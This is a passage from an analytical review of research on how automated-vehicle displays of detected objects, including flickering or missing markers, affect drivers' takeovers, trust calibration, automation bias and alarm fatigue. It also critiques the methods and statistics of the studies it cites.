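Whether drivers took over matters more than how they rated their awareness. They took over in 186 of the 218 events in the summary of results, about 85%. Display type had no significant main effect on takeovers (p = 0.2). The regression behind this result also included self-rated awareness, so its estimate of the display's effect would leave out any benefit that came through awareness. Wang and colleagues looked for such a benefit with a path analysis, which separates each display's effect through awareness from its direct effect.

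Showing boxes alone was associated with an increase of 0.840 in awareness, and each unit of awareness was associated with an increase of 0.512 in the tendency to take over. The product of the two is the indirect effect, 0.431 after allowing for rounding. The direct effect was 0.009. These numbers are on the model's own scale, not in percentage points.

| Display, compared with none | Trust rating | Effect on takeover through awareness | Direct effect on takeover | Sum of the two effects |
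|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | no significant difference | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | +15.5 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Boxes and path | +20.8 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant and none of the direct ones were. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped people take over mainly by improving their awareness. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the problem. Someone who has just braked in time will probably remember having been alert, so success may have raised the awareness ratings, even if awareness also contributed to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings.

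The direct effects are also very uncertain. For boxes, the confidence interval runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the direct effect could be harmful enough to cancel the indirect one. For the planned path, the estimated direct and indirect effects cancel almost exactly. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type. It can't show that boxes fail to help, and its evidence that they do help is only indirect.

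A planned path drawn as a green line through a pedestrian ought to be easier to notice than a missing box, because the driver can see it. The experiment showed no sign that it was, though it was too small to settle the question. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path on the windshield improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

People who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, trusted the system more than people who saw no display, by 15.5 and 20.8 points (individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91). They gave these ratings after events in which the car had failed and the display had just shown it about to drive through a hazard. Perhaps they felt that they understood the car better and reported that as trust. The result is still worrying, because if trust calibration had worked, people whose display revealed six failures should not have trusted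 the car more than people who had no display.

Light and visibility mattered far more than the display. With other factors equal, the odds of taking over at night were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds, so a driver with a 97% chance of taking over by day would have had about a 68% chance at night. Drivers also took over about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view from the start. This fits the point that people mostly have to find the hazard on the road before a missing box can help them. Self-rated awareness was 0.25 points lower at night according to the results table and the text beside it, although the paper's discussion describes it as higher.

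A takeover could count as "successful" in this experiment even if the driver would have crashed. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the event. The average takeover lead time was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 meters in that time and needs about 12 meters of hard braking to stop on a dry road. Many drivers who counted as successful could have hit something.

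The outcomes Wang and colleagues analyzed also leave out takeovers that drivers made when nothing was wrong, although the team logged these as errors. A driver who brakes for every parked car would catch all the failures without knowing anything about the automation's limits. The published results therefore can't show whether boxes helped drivers tell the failures from situations the car was handling.

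Conditions were favorable for noticing errors. A practice drive with one silent failure had taught everyone what to look for, and the real failures then came about every five minutes. An owner who has driven for months without a serious failure has much less reason to check that every pedestrian has a box.

The experiment didn't include a smoothed display. If a smoothing filter had lost the same pedestrian, its picture would have looked just like the one with the missing box. Because the experiment compares boxes with no boxes, its results tentatively support showing drivers what the car detects, but they don't help a carmaker decide how much to filter the detections first.

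### When drivers can check the picture

The third premise, that drivers compare the display with the road, holds only if they can see the road well enough. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, put 28 people in a simulated car that overtook slower traffic in fog. Visibility was 50 meters, which the car covered in 1.8 seconds at its usual 100 km/h. The car's simulated radar could detect vehicles through the fog, and the car never caused an accident. It was a Level 4 car, so participants did not have to supervise it, but they were told to press the brake to stop an overtaking maneuver whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

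Half the participants had a bird's-eye view on the center screen, showing the road ahead and any oncoming vehicles. Half of those with the view and half of those without it met oncoming traffic. This made four groups of seven people, and each person did four overtaking maneuvers. People with both the view and the traffic could see a vehicle on the screen and then watch it come out of the fog when it should. People with the view but no traffic saw only an empty oncoming lane.

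People who could check the picture rejected 18% of the maneuvers, while the other three groups rejected 68% on average, with no significant differences between them. The bird's-eye view alone did not help. People who had the view but met no traffic trusted the car less, and felt more at odds with what it was doing, than people without the view.

In the fog, nobody could tell whether an empty lane on the screen meant that no vehicle was coming or that the radar had missed one. This ambiguity makes a missing marker hard to interpret, and the participants seem to have been understandably unimpressed by the display.

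They also seem to have drawn narrow conclusions. The view correctly showed the slower vehicle ahead, which everyone could see for themselves, but this did not reassure the people who had never seen the car detect oncoming traffic. So a driver who sees a traffic cone flicker on a raw display may not wrongly lose trust in the car's detection of trucks, but may also fail to suspect that it has trouble with cyclists.

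The groups were so small that one person rejecting all four maneuvers would move a group's rate by 14 percentage points. The confidence interval for the key result only just excluded zero. Woide and colleagues had usable eye-tracking data from only eight people, so it is unclear whether the two groups with the view looked at it equally. Stress also fell by about half over the four maneuvers across all groups combined, which suggests that people relaxed partly because nothing bad had happened.

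More importantly, the display in this experiment was always right. Participants learned something the car could do, whereas drivers are supposed to learn from a raw display what the car can't do, which takes much longer. Suppose a system misses 15% of oncoming vehicles. A driver who checks four of them has about a 52% chance (0.85⁴) of seeing no misses, in which case they may well conclude that the system is reliable. If the system misses one vehicle in a thousand, the driver would have to check about 700 to have an even chance of seeing at least one miss. Drivers can discover frequent errors by watching the display, but they may not see a rare, serious error until it causes a crash.

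### Following a wrong marker

People don't always compare a marker with the thing it marks, even when they know the marker may be wrong. In the headset study by Warden and colleagues, which didn't involve driving or supervising a vehicle, 56 psychology students looked for a target among 48 brick models spread around a room. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds and then searched, sometimes with a cue. The cue was an arrow pointing at the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

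For half the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials and indicated a similar-looking model instead of the target. On those trials, the target was not in the room, and the right answer was to report that. The instructions warned these students that the cues might be unreliable.

Students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. Students answered fastest with the arrow, but it was also the aid they most often followed when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly checking the evidence. Students did slow down on trials with wrong cues, so some may have sensed a problem before accepting the cue.

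The picture probably did better because students could compare it with the object in front of them, while with the arrow they had to rely on their memory of a five-second look. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 13% and 43% is large.

Gross misclassifications should be easier to catch than a switched brick model, because a driver can see that a "cyclist" on the windshield is walking without having to remember a picture. But to notice that a box sits a meter to one side of a child, or that the display shows one person where two are walking close together, the driver has to look as carefully as the students should have. The experiment suggests that many people won't, particularly when the markers are convenient and usually right.

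### What one researcher inferred from Tesla's screen

Even an expert looking for mismatches between the display and the road can find them hard to interpret correctly. In May 2017 Heather Knight, a robotics researcher at Stanford, published an essay about a drive she and a colleague took in a Tesla with Autopilot in southern California. She estimated from the car's display that Autopilot classified about 30% of other cars and 1% of cyclists, and advised people never to use it around bicycles (Ingram, 2017, *Tesla's Autopilot Tech Is a Danger to Cyclists, Robotics Expert Says*). Tesla has since replaced both the software and the display, so her figures are only of historical interest.

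Knight gave the display an A+ and called it her favorite feature of the car because it helped the driver understand the car's shortcomings. Her experience illustrates the argument for raw displays. She compared the screen with the road, concluded that the car had a specific weakness, and used that conclusion to set a rule for using the car.

The conclusion may still have been wrong. As Knight herself pointed out, a car that can't classify an object may still detect that something is there. The screen left out seven cars out of ten, and if Autopilot had failed to detect all of those, it is hard to see how it could have worked well in most situations, as she reported. The display probably left out many cars that the software had detected, and it may have done the same with cyclists. Ingram mentions a Tesla owner who said the car had prevented a possible accident with a cyclist who was texting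 and swerved in front of it. One anecdote doesn't establish that the car detected cyclists well, but only the car's behavior could have settled the question.

The 1% was also a rough impression. At that rate, a driver would have to pass about a hundred cyclists to expect one on the screen, and Ingram's article gives no count. Some readers objected that the essay offered too little evidence and that its title, which said "bikers will die", was inflammatory. The Drive's *When Stanford Roboticists Review Tesla Autopilot, They Don’t Send Their Best* went further and accused Knight of "a shocking level of misunderstanding" of Autopilot.

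Knight's advice was still reasonable for a driver who could not find out what the missing markers meant. If the car did detect cyclists, a driver who followed the advice lost some convenience on streets with bicycles. A driver who wrongly took a steady marker as proof that the car would avoid a cyclist could injure or kill someone. Unlike most owners, Knight was trained in how people interact with robots, was looking for weaknesses, and had someone else in the car, so one of them could study the screen while the other watched the road.

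## How visible errors change trust and felt safety

After her drive, Heather Knight trusted Autopilot less around bicycles, although she thought it worked well in most situations. Many studies of visible errors can't detect such a specific change because they compare people's average scores for trust or felt safety. It is also easy to mistake a lower score for better judgment.

### Lower trust and better-calibrated trust

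A drop in trust is an improvement only if the person trusted the car too much beforehand and the error is evidence about how the car drives. Someone whose trust was already about right may switch off a useful system or brake when nothing is wrong. If the error is unrelated to how the car drives, a drop can bring the person closer to the right level of trust only by luck.

Suppose a car handles 99% of motorway merges and 80% of unlit crossings without help. Two drivers, Ana and Ben, both start out believing it handles 95% of each. After some time with a raw display, Ana believes it handles 88% of each, while Ben believes it handles 95% of the merges and 81% of the crossings. Averaged over the two situations, each driver's trust has fallen by 7 points.

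Ana's beliefs are no more accurate than before. She used to be 4 points too low on merges and 15 too high on crossings, and she is now 11 too low and 8 too high, for a total error of 19 points both times. Ben is 4 points too low on merges and 1 too high on crossings. A questionnaire that measured only overall trust in the car would give them the same score, although only Ben knows where to watch it closely. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask about merges and crossings separately and know how often the car fails at each.

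Felt safety is how safe a person feels during the ride, and it can change independently of trust. Many people who consider airliners reliable still feel unsafe on them. Any drop in felt safety is a loss for passengers, but a little unease might be useful for a Level 2 driver if it keeps their eyes on the road.

### Harmless and consequential errors

How a supervising driver should respond to a perception error depends on whether the error would change how the car drives and whether the display shows it.

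| | The display shows the error | The display hides the error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless error | Keep supervising as before. Trust in the car's driving should hardly change. | Keep supervising as before. The driver loses almost nothing by not knowing. |
| Consequential error | Brake or steer now, and trust the car less in similar situations. | Brake or steer on the evidence of the road alone. Trust should fall, but the driver may have no reason to lower it until the car does something wrong. |

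This table is hard to apply because a harmless error and a consequential one can look alike on a screen, as with the Zurich carriage and the woman in Tempe. It makes sense for drivers to respond cautiously in the moment, since moving a foot to the brake takes little effort, but to change their general opinion of the car more slowly.

Whether an error matters can also depend on the situation. Mistaking a motorcycle for a bicycle doesn't matter if the motorcycle is parked, but it could matter a great deal if the car is about to turn across its path. As Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out in *A Transparency Paradox* (2024), the two look alike but differ in what they can do. Repeated harmless misclassifications are therefore some evidence that the software might make a consequential one, so trust should fall a little. How much depends on how often the same weakness causes both kinds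 of error, which a carmaker could estimate from its driving logs but an owner could not.

A smoothed display is useful mainly because it hides harmless errors, but its main danger is that it can hide consequential ones too. The filters described earlier can't distinguish the two because they use how long and how confidently the software detects something, not what the car will do about it.

### Passengers who heard the errors

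Omeiza and colleagues tested how harmless errors affect passengers. In a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset, 39 people aged 18 to 59 took three rides through a virtual city, each lasting roughly four to five minutes. They didn't have to supervise the car and couldn't take over. A voice announced nearby road users and gave reasons for the car's maneuvers, such as stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane. The errors were spoken, so passengers could hear them without looking at a screen, which removes one of the main obstacles drivers face with a raw display.

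On one ride, 1 of the 22 announcements was wrong, when the voice called a car a van. On another, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist and described a green traffic light as switched off. The remaining ride used wording too vague to reveal such errors. The voice called cars, motorcycles and bicycles "vehicles", pedestrians "road users", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without mentioning its color. The researchers wrote the errors into the announcements. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

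After each ride, passengers rated their felt safety, their anxiety and their wish to take over on seven-point scales. During the ride, they could press a button whenever an explanation or a decision made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average | 1 of 22 wrong | 12 of 24 wrong | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.93 | 3.86 | 4.89 |
| Anxiety | 2.79 | 3.93 | 2.81 |
| Wish to take over | 3.31 | 3.87 | 2.79 |
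| Button presses per ride | 1.64 | 4.90 | 2.26 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious when half the announcements were wrong than when only one was. They did not object to every error, though. They pressed the button only about three more times on the ride with 11 more errors, so they either missed many of the errors or didn't mind them.

The abstract's claim that vague explanations "led to lower feelings of safety" is stronger than the paper's tests support. Average felt safety on the vague ride was only 0.04 points lower than on the ride with one error and 1.03 points higher than on the ride with 12 errors, and neither difference was significant. The test compared how each passenger ranked the three rides, and the published average ranks imply a corrected p-value of about 0.065 for the difference between the vague ride and the 12-error ride. Vague explanations may well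 have made people feel safer than 12 audible errors did, but 39 passengers were not enough to establish this.

The experiment also did not compare hiding a set of errors with revealing the same set. The paper does not specify how many errors were behind the vague wording. Because the errors never affected the driving, a passenger on that ride heard no obvious mistakes.

Passengers' wish to take over did not differ significantly between the rides with 1 and 12 errors, and Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers may tolerate disclosed errors better than expected. They report that the wish was significantly stronger with 12 errors than with vague wording (adjusted p = 0.017). The published ranks suggest that this value was not adjusted for the three comparisons, and adjusting it would give about 0.05. The passengers also knew that they couldn't take over, so their answers are weak evidence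 about what a driver with working pedals would do.

The roads could also explain part of the difference between the rides, because each ride had its own route, although the order of the rides varied from person to person. Five passengers commented on aggressive maneuvers after the ride with 12 errors, compared with three after the ride with one error and one after the vague ride.

The passengers' written comments help explain their ratings. After the ride with 12 errors, 25 of the 39 described the explanations as implausible. One wrote that they would have wanted more control at traffic lights, because they could judge better than the car whether a light was working. This was a sensible conclusion, since a car that misreads a green light might misread a red one. But it was wrong about this car, because the experimenters had made sure, without the passenger knowing, that the car would obey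 every light.

The fall in felt safety was therefore reasonable given what passengers knew, but it did not make their trust more accurate, because the car drove safely on all three rides. An interface that shows an error without showing whether it matters will often have this effect. Some passengers still judged the car by its driving. Seven said they felt safe on the ride with 12 errors, and a few praised the car for stopping for obstacles even though it mislabeled them.

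Another passenger felt that the vague wording showed a better understanding of the surroundings, since the car's descriptions were correct. But a general label like "vehicle" is more likely to be correct than a specific one like "van", so this accuracy came from giving less detail. A smoothed display could make the same kind of impression by drawing every vehicle as the same gray block.

Lower felt safety might be worth accepting if it made people more watchful. One passenger on the ride with 12 errors wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching to check that the car was making the right decisions. That spoiled the ride for the passenger, but a Level 2 driver is supposed to monitor the car this way.

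The eye-tracking data weakly suggest the same effect. Omeiza and colleagues measured how far each passenger's gaze was from that of a researcher who had watched the road and the announced road users. The average distance was 3.2 on the ride with 12 errors and 7.7 on the ride with one, which suggests that passengers who heard more errors paid more attention to traffic. However, the paper's discussion describes this difference the other way round. One researcher's gaze, recorded on a different route for each ride, is also a poor standard for comparison.

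### Viewers who saw the errors

Errors drawn on a picture of the road have had a less consistent effect. Colley and colleagues, who argue that visible errors calibrate trust, ran two online studies of displays that color in the objects a car detects. Participants watched videos of a highly automated car that they did not have to supervise.

In the first study, 32 people watched five videos of the same simulated ride, each about 50 seconds long. One video had no coloring, and the others colored the detected objects either on a tablet in the car or directly on the view through the windows. Average trust was 4.29 without coloring and 5.17 when the view through the windows showed all the detected objects in color, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The simulation colored every object perfectly, so this result can't show how people respond to errors.

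The second study used a real detection network on a video of a ride through the center of Ulm, Germany. A different group of 41 people watched the ride with and without the coloring. The network made mistakes, and the researchers left the flicker in to convey its uncertainty. Average trust was 3.32 with the coloring and 3.31 without it.

An unchanged average could mean that the display affected nobody, or that it raised some people's trust and lowered others'. One participant wrote that the coloring made them realize how bad the recognition still was, and called their trust without it "over-trust". Supporters of raw displays hope for this response. Another participant wanted as little flicker as possible, ideally none. These comments don't show how common either reaction was.

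More surprisingly, participants rated the car's ability to recognize things higher when they saw the flawed coloring. The plain video didn't show that the car had detected anything, so even a flickering marker may have been reassuring. Comparing a raw display with no display therefore mixes the reassurance of seeing some detections with the worry of seeing some errors. To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers would have had to show the same ride with smoothed coloring as well. The two studies can't replace that comparison because they used different rides and participants.

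The errors also had no effect on the driving, because the researchers filmed the ride with a phone from the passenger seat and ran the network on the footage. A viewer who lost trust after seeing the errors would have learned something about a detection network but nothing about how a car using it would drive.

In *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, half of them college students, to upload a video of traffic that they thought would be difficult for an automated car. A website then colored the objects that one network detected and marked whether a second network predicted that each pedestrian would cross. It processed each frame separately, with no smoothing over time, so the display showed the networks' output almost unaltered.

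Participants noticed many errors. The software marked people in a shop window and in pictures on a passing bus as pedestrians, and it marked trash containers as cars. It also missed some cars directly ahead. One participant found the number of false pedestrians "shocking".

Participants' overall trust barely changed, at 3.11 without the markings and 3.09 with them. But their agreement that the car recognizes all signposts fell from 5.14 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, apparently because several of them had noticed missing markers on signs, including one for a 60 km/h speed limit. The corresponding rating for pedestrians stayed at 4.73 despite many false detections. Participants were rating whether the car recognizes all pedestrians, and a false detection is no evidence that it misses real ones.

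This resembles Ben's change more than Ana's, and suggests that people who see raw errors can think less of one ability without trusting the whole car less. The evidence is thin, because Jansen and colleagues compared 20 ratings, and a few would probably differ by chance. On a separate questionnaire about trust in the specific situation, participants rated the car's performance lower, so whether trust fell depends partly on how the researchers asked. Participants also rated the car's steering higher with the markings, although the markings contained no information about steering and about a third of the videos showed a pedestrian's view.

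Jansen and colleagues also showed 76 people in the United States a prepared video with detections, predicted movements and the car's planned path. Average trust was 3.07 without this information and 3.22 with it, not a significant difference. Viewers found the annotated video more mentally demanding. One constantly felt that the car was about to hit someone, while another thought they could trust it much more. A maker that chose a display by its average trust score would overlook these opposite reactions.

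The video came from *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* (2022), an earlier online study with 216 participants. In it, Colley, Rädler and colleagues interpreted their results as a sign that people overtrust automated vehicles. According to Jansen and colleagues, participants in that study generally rated the car's abilities lower when the video combined several kinds of information. For instance, they rated its pedestrian recognition lower than in the video without any such information. This can't establish that people trusted the car too much, because a recorded ride with planned paths that the researchers added by hand can't show what the car could have done. People may still have assumed too much when they couldn't see the software's output.

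### Studies that varied the amount of information

Some studies often cited in this debate tested how much a display should show, not whether it should show errors. In one of them, *To See or Not To See*, Ekman, Johansson and Sochor (2016) used a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. They presented it as level 3 automation under NHTSA's scheme at the time, meaning the driver could hand over the driving but had to be available to take it back. Participants experienced three displays of recognized objects, each revealing a different amount about how the system worked.

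Ekman and colleagues found that feedback about recognized objects can increase trust, and that people prefer a moderate amount of it. That preference doesn't support hiding errors, because the displays differed in how much they showed, not in how often they were wrong. Someone might want fewer objects on a screen even if all of them were correct. The higher trust was also not necessarily better founded. The car's behavior depended on a hidden driver's skill, so participants could not learn the limits of an automated system from the display.

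Flohr, Valiyaveettil and colleagues (2023) used the method on public roads with live detections in *Prototyping Autonomous Vehicle Windshields with AR and Real-Time Object Detection Visualization*. *Prototyping for autonomous driving* (Barra, Flohr and Wallach, 2025) describes how 30 passengers rode through a city in an electric Mercedes van while a windshield display drew boxes around objects as the software detected them. The passengers did not have to supervise the car. The researchers told them that the person in the driver's seat was there as a precaution for emergencies, and 73% believed this story and thought the car was driving itself.

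The team compared displays with different amounts of information, including one with a status bar that counted the detected objects of each kind. Feedback about detected objects improved acceptance and the ride experience, and many passengers thought the boxes helped them understand and trust the system. Some found the boxes too distracting, and most would have preferred to see only objects that affected their ride.

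The detector ran live in city traffic, so it very probably made visible errors, and Barra and colleagues say its limited performance needs improvement. But the researchers did not vary those errors, and no human driver's decisions depended on them. The result is encouraging for makers who want to show live detections to passengers, but it doesn't indicate how many errors passengers will accept or whether a supervising driver would learn anything from them.

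In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025), 114 people played the role of remote assistants online, helping driverless vehicles that have stopped in a situation they can't handle. Each person watched seven simulated scenes, such as a construction site blocking the road. Depending on the group, the scenes showed detected people and vehicles in boxes, colored in, both, or unmarked.

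Brandt and colleagues expected the more informative markings to lower trust by making people aware of the system's limits. Average trust ranged only from 3.14 to 3.23 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. But the markings could hardly have revealed any limits, because the videos showed what the researchers called "a perfect system", with no missed, false or flickering detections. Boxes and coloring therefore seem to produce similar trust when both are always right, but the study did not test how people react when either one is wrong.

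### Explaining an error or announcing it in advance

People may react differently to an error if they know why it happened. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) provides the classic evidence, from three studies that did not involve cars. Students looked at slides of terrain at the US Army's Fort Sill and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid also gave an answer.

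The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might go wrong. The explanation helps when the aid is reliable, because without it people would reject good advice after a few mistakes. But it also raised trust and reliance when the aid's performance did not justify them, even though knowing the reason for an error doesn't make the next one less likely.

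The same thing could happen in a car. Suppose its software misses 1% of pedestrians at noon and 10% in low sun, and a driver who has seen a few errors assumes it misses 5% at any hour. The driver then learns that low sun can blind the cameras. Ideally, they would trust the car more at noon and less toward sunset. But if they are simply reassured that the errors have a cause, they may decide that the car misses only 2% of pedestrians at any hour. That estimate is more accurate than the old one at noon but much less accurate in low sun, when the software misses five times as many pedestrians as the driver believes.

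If the driver seldom drives in low sun, their overall trust could rise in both cases, so researchers couldn't tell from a higher score which had happened. To tell whether an explanation repaired trust or merely inflated it, they would have to check whether people rely on the car more where it does well and less where it does badly.

*The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) studied advance notice of a malfunction. In the second of its two simulator experiments, 47 people played *Angry Birds* on a tablet while a highly automated car drove them along a motorway. A beep sounded once a minute, and they had to look up and touch the steering wheel each time.

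About half of the participants learned before the drive that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop in a safe mode. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. In some drives from each group, the car malfunctioned once. It gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

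Among the 11 people who experienced the malfunction without the explanation, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 5.55 after the next automated overtaking maneuver. Among the 12 who had received the explanation, it went from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. The dip and recovery were statistically significant only in the group without the explanation. Telling people about malfunctions in advance didn't noticeably lower their trust before the drive, which should reassure carmakers who worry that honesty will put customers off.

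The evidence that advance notice prevents the dip is weaker than this makes it seem. Kraus and colleagues tested each group separately and found a significant dip in one but not the other. They did not test whether the size of the dip differed between the groups, and with groups this small, the difference might not have been significant. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice stop, since everyone who received one received the other. Sitting through a safe stop could make people calmer during the next one, whether or not they know about white trucks.

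The malfunction was also very different from a missing marker, because the car detected the problem, signaled it and stopped safely. Staying calm was appropriate because the safe mode worked as the researchers had described. A driver who stayed equally calm when a pedestrian's marker disappeared would be relying on the car to handle a problem it might not have detected. By the end of the drive, people who had experienced the malfunction rated their trust in the car at about 5.9 out of 7 with or without the explanation, and the experiment could not show whether that was too high.

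A carmaker can warn drivers in advance only about weaknesses it knows of, and no car can explain a missed detection as it happens. Usually the most the maker can offer is a general warning, such as Volvo's about toddlers and other very short pedestrians. Such a warning helps if drivers respond by watching more carefully near a nursery school, but it does harm if they find its frankness reassuring and relax, because the car is no better at detecting toddlers than before.

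## When drivers stop heeding visible errors

After a few weeks with a raw display, an owner may stop reacting to flickering markers. That could be sensible, because most of the flicker may not affect how the car drives. But it becomes dangerous if the owner also ignores the rare marker that does matter.

### Alarm fatigue and similar problems

Alarm fatigue means that people respond less, or later, to a signal because it usually did not matter before. It is easy to confuse with other effects of a flickering screen.

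| | What the driver does or feels | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fatigue | Reacts less, or later, even to an error that matters | Stage a consequential error after few and after many harmless ones |
| Annoyance | Dislikes the display, but may still heed it | Ask the driver |
| Distraction | Looks at the flicker instead of the road | Track the driver's eyes |
| Workload | Spends more mental effort on working out what the markers mean | Use effort ratings or performance on a second task |
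| Justified discounting | Ignores errors that carry almost no information, but reacts to the others | Compare reactions to both kinds of error |

Annoyance and inattention to errors can occur separately. One driver may find the flicker irritating and still look up every time, while another has stopped noticing it and so feels no irritation. The second driver's display would score better on a questionnaire about annoyance.

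Alarm fatigue and justified discounting are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the driver doesn't react to most errors. Suppose two drivers no longer react when the markers of traffic cones flicker. Then the marker of a pedestrian at the edge of the car's lane starts to flicker. One driver, who has learned to discount only the cone errors, looks up and moves a foot to the brake. The other does nothing, because alarm fatigue has led them to ignore the whole display.

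### Is a flickering marker an alarm?

A collision warning sounds in situations that its designers decided call for a response. Nobody designed a flickering marker to mean anything. It makes no sound and requires no response, and ignoring it usually has no immediate consequences. A collision warning also signals a danger on the road, whereas a flicker is evidence that the car may be mishandling something there.

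Research on alarms can still be useful if we treat a visible error as the alarm and a consequential error as the danger. A harmless visible error is a false alarm, even if the object is real, as with the flickering cones. A consequential error that the display hides is a missed alarm. A raw display gives more false alarms than a smoothed one but fewer missed alarms.

The arithmetic of rare events applies to any signal, including a silent display. People probably also learn to discount a display that has seldom mattered, as they do with noisy alarms. But the effect sizes that researchers have measured with sounds do not carry over to a screen. A loud alarm reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, and every false one interrupts them. Most flickers on a center screen happen while the driver is looking at the road, so they don't annoy the driver or teach them anything. A driver may also ignore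 the screen because they never looked at it much, rather than from fatigue.

### How often a visible error matters

Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false alarm rate will sound mostly when no collision is coming. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) described this basic problem in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, using a mathematical analysis rather than an experiment.

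To apply this to a raw display, divide a drive into ten-second stretches. Let *b* be the probability that a consequential error occurs in a given stretch. Let *h* be the probability that the screen shows an error in a stretch with a consequential error, and *f* the probability that it shows one in a stretch without. The chance that a visible error matters is then

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the number of stretches in which the screen shows a consequential error, and the denominator is the number in which it shows any error.

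Suppose, with invented numbers, that the screen shows 30 errors an hour and that 1 in 1,000 is consequential. It then shows a consequential error about every 33 hours, along with 999 harmless ones. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is roughly once a month. These figures follow if a consequential error occurs every 30 hours (*b* = 1/10,800), the screen shows 90% of such errors (*h* = 0.9), and a harmless error appears in one stretch out of 12 (*f* = 1/12).

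Improving *h* hardly helps, because even if the screen showed every consequential error, only about 1 visible error in 900 would matter. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the harmless errors and nothing else would raise the figure to about 1 in 100. If the filter also hid half of the visible consequential errors, the figure would be about 1 in 200. Each visible error would still be five times as likely to matter as without the filter, but the driver would lose the chance to see the consequential errors it hid.

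Responding to a 1-in-1,000 signal is worthwhile if the effort and risk of the response are less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the error matters. Braking at every error would mean braking 30 times an hour, almost always for nothing, and could cause a rear-end crash. Looking up at the road takes a supervising driver almost no effort, since they should be looking there anyway. It is therefore sensible not to brake at every flicker, but a driver who sees the flicker and no longer even looks up may have alarm fatigue.

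The average also obscures large differences in how likely errors are to matter. Suppose 3 of the 30 hourly errors involve road users near the car's path, and these 3 account for 90% of the consequential errors. About 1 in 110 errors near the path would then be consequential, compared with 1 in 9,000 of the rest. A driver who can tell the two groups apart could ignore the other 27 errors each hour at little risk.

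### False alarms compared with misses

If false alarms do more harm than misses, that would count against raw displays. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared their effects on 32 students doing two computer tasks at once. The students used a joystick to control a drifting target. They also had to read a difficult gauge and press a key if a value had left its permitted range. Such a failure occurred in half of the 30-second trials.

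One group had no help with the gauge. The others had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice. The second group's aid was always right, the third's gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the fourth's missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials.

When an alarm was true, students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.37 for those whose aid missed failures. A car at 50 km/h covers about 18 meters in the extra 1.3 seconds. These students still responded to 93% of true alarms, so they had not stopped heeding the alarms, but they seem to have checked the gauge first. Overall, they were slower and less accurate at detecting failures than students with no aid.

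Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the alarm is silent. In this experiment, misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered both. Students whose aid gave false alarms controlled the target worse even while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

This is weaker support for smoothed displays than it seems, because the students knew in advance which kind of mistake their aid would make. Those whose aid missed failures knew that its silence meant little, and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed. A driver with a smoothed display gets no such notice and may assume from the steady picture that the car has everything under control.

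The experiment also differed from driving in how often the alarms were right and how much feedback people got. Even the aid that gave false alarms was right in 40 of its 72 alerts, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show students whether they had answered correctly. A driver with a raw display sees far fewer errors that matter and usually doesn't learn whether a particular flicker mattered.

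Where people look when they stop relying on an alarm also matters. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they flew simulated drones. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's attention toward the gauges and away from their other tasks. A driver who doubts a marker has to check it against the road, which is where a Level 2 driver should be looking. Lower reliance on the display, a drawback in the drone flights, could therefore be a benefit in a car, as long as the flicker doesn't keep drawing the driver's eyes back to the screen.

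### Errors that drivers can explain

Drivers tolerate unneeded warnings much better when they can see what triggered them. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) had 64 people aged 20 to 35 drive through a simulated city for about 27 minutes. The participants drove the car themselves rather than supervising automation. Half of them also had to search through phrases on a touchscreen.

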